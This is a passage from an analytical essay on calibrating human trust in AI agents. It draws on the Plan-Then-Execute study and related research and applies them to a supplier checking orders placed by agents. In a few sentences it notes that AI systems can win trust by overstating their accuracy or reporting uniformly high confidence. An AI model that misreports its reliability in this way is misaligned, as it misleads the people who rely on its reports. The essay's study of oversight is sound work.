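In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested calibration with an AI agent that handled everyday tasks. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, leaving out those who failed an attention check and four who produced mostly low-quality plans. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026 standards. In a simulation, it carried out six tasks, including paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. It wrote a plan for each task, then executed it step by step. Some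 participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both and some neither.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that experts had given top marks or distrusted any other plan. The average score was 0.50. Three of the agent's six original plans had flaws, so a person who trusted all six would also have scored 0.50.

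Participants who could not change anything trusted about 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so their trust was almost no evidence of a plan's quality (a likelihood ratio of about 1.01). In one flawed plan, a single step combined two currency transactions, and the agent carried out only one of them. The task failed every time unless someone edited the plan, yet at least 80% of the participants who could not edit it trusted it.

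The measure somewhat understates how well participants predicted the agent's results. The plan for paying the credit card bill had flaws, but the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time without human help, so participants who expected a correct result were usually right, though the measure counted them as wrong. Relying on a correct plan could also be a mistake. The plan for the trip to Japan got top marks, but the agent working alone usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and it succeeded only about 6% of the time.

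Participants did better at judging results. Their calibration score for execution was 0.64, compared with about 0.52 for someone who trusted every result.

He and colleagues had expected participation to improve calibration, but it did not. Editing the plan made no significant difference to calibration on five tasks and worsened it on the sixth. It also slightly lowered the average quality of plans, mostly because people changed plans that were already correct. Participants who took part in planning and execution reported more mental effort. Correcting the agent during execution raised success on the trip task from about 5% to about 23%, so people can fix some errors even if taking part doesn't improve their judgement of the outcome.

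The stakes were low. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for judging correctly whether to trust the agent. A clerk who has to explain a loss of 36,000 might check more carefully. Experience may not help her, though, since participants who said they had used automated assistants more were slightly worse at judging the agent's results.

### When trust and reliance come apart

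People may rely heavily on a source they do not trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more trustworthy than AI but relied more on the AI, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously. The researchers conclude that making AI more accurate or easier to understand may not reduce overreliance that comes mainly from convenience. A clerk could doubt an agent's order and still approve it, because approving takes one click and phoning Firm B takes half an hour.

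Relying too little on an agent is also a danger. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people rejected good AI assistance more often than they accepted bad assistance, though this varied considerably with the context. A supplier that worried only about clerks trusting agents too much might add warnings that lead them to refuse sound orders. At a 0.97 chance of payment, the supplier forgoes an expected 2,920 with each refusal.

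### Accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations

Telling people how accurate a system is can change how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a device that helped soldiers distinguish friends from enemies. Participants who knew how reliable the device was trusted it more and relied on it more than those who did not. A reliability figure helps only if it is true, and He and colleagues point out that systems can gain trust by overstating their performance. The figure for Firm B's agent should therefore come from someone other than Firm B.

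A confidence score goes further by giving a separate figure for each case, which could improve resolution. But Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If an agent reports 99% confidence in every order, the clerk can't use the score to tell which orders are more likely to be right.

Even accurate confidence scores may not lead to better decisions. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their decisions. One likely reason is that people need to know something the AI doesn't. If the same orders are difficult for both the clerk and the software, a low score warns her of a problem she can't solve alone. She could use the warning if she could ask for a credit report or a larger deposit.

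Results on explanations are inconsistent. He et al. report that explanations reduced overreliance in some studies and underreliance in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes work in which some teams that saw explanations deferred to the AI without examining its advice. An explanation is most likely to help if the clerk can check it quickly. For example, she can check "The order is within the October limit of 50,000" against the mandate, but not "Firm B has a strong commitment to its partners."

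### Whether checking pays

In the example of 1,000 orders, the mandate check is worth 2,160 per order received. Without evidence or deposits, the supplier would refuse every order and earn nothing. With the check, it ships 740 orders, gaining 2,880,000 on the 720 sound ones and losing 720,000 on the 20 bad ones. If the software cost 20,000 to install, it would pay for itself after ten orders. If buyers would accept a 60% deposit, the supplier could already expect 800 per order without checking, so the check would add only 1,360.

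Additional checks are worth less. Once an order has a mandate, the credit report is worth about 290, because it lets the supplier refuse some firms that are likely to default. The token signed with the same key is worth about 50, which is the average saving from catching the one bad order in 740 that lacks it.

The objection is stronger for small orders. If every amount is a hundredth as large, the order is worth 400 and the mandate check is worth 21.60. An automatic check would still be worthwhile, but a phone call that took 25 worth of a clerk's time would not. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which a task is so minor, predictable and short that negotiating and verifying would cost more than they are worth. A supplier could set a similar floor for orders, but it should also cap each buyer's total debt. Otherwise, a fraudster could place a hundred orders of 400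 without being checked.

The experiment by He and colleagues supports part of the objection. Their participants worked harder when they reviewed plans but did not judge the plans any better. A supplier can still check signatures, because software can do this without anyone's attention. It should save its clerks' time for the few orders where they can find out something new, for example by calling Firm B about an unusual delivery address.

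### Badges that nobody reads

People can trust an agent more just because they see evidence displayed, even if nobody has checked it. Suppose Firm B's orders carry a green badge reading "Signed and fully logged", and nobody at the supplier checks the signature or opens the log. If bad buyers can display the badge as easily as sound ones, the chance of payment is still 0.80. A clerk who treated the badge as a checked mandate would put the chance at 0.97 and ship at an expected loss of 4,000.

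Participants who trusted the flawed plans made a similar mistake, even though they had the full text in front of them. The complacency experiments suggest that clerks will be less likely to notice a failed check after a long run of successful ones. None of these studies tested badges or audit logs, so the size of the effect on a credit clerk is unknown.

The supplier can reduce the risk by having its software verify the signature and hold any order that fails, whatever the clerk thinks of it. The software could show the badge only after making the check itself, and state what it checked. A message such as "Mandate valid for 40,000, solvency not checked" is less reassuring than a green badge, but it shows the clerk what remains uncertain.

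The supplier can also test its clerks as Jacovi and colleagues test for warranted trust, by changing the quality of the evidence and seeing whether trust changes with it. It could slip 20 forged orders into a month's work, each with a convincing badge and an invalid signature, and cancel any that the clerks approve before the goods leave the warehouse. If the clerks approve 15 of the 20, the supplier should require software to check the signature before a clerk's approval can release goods on credit.
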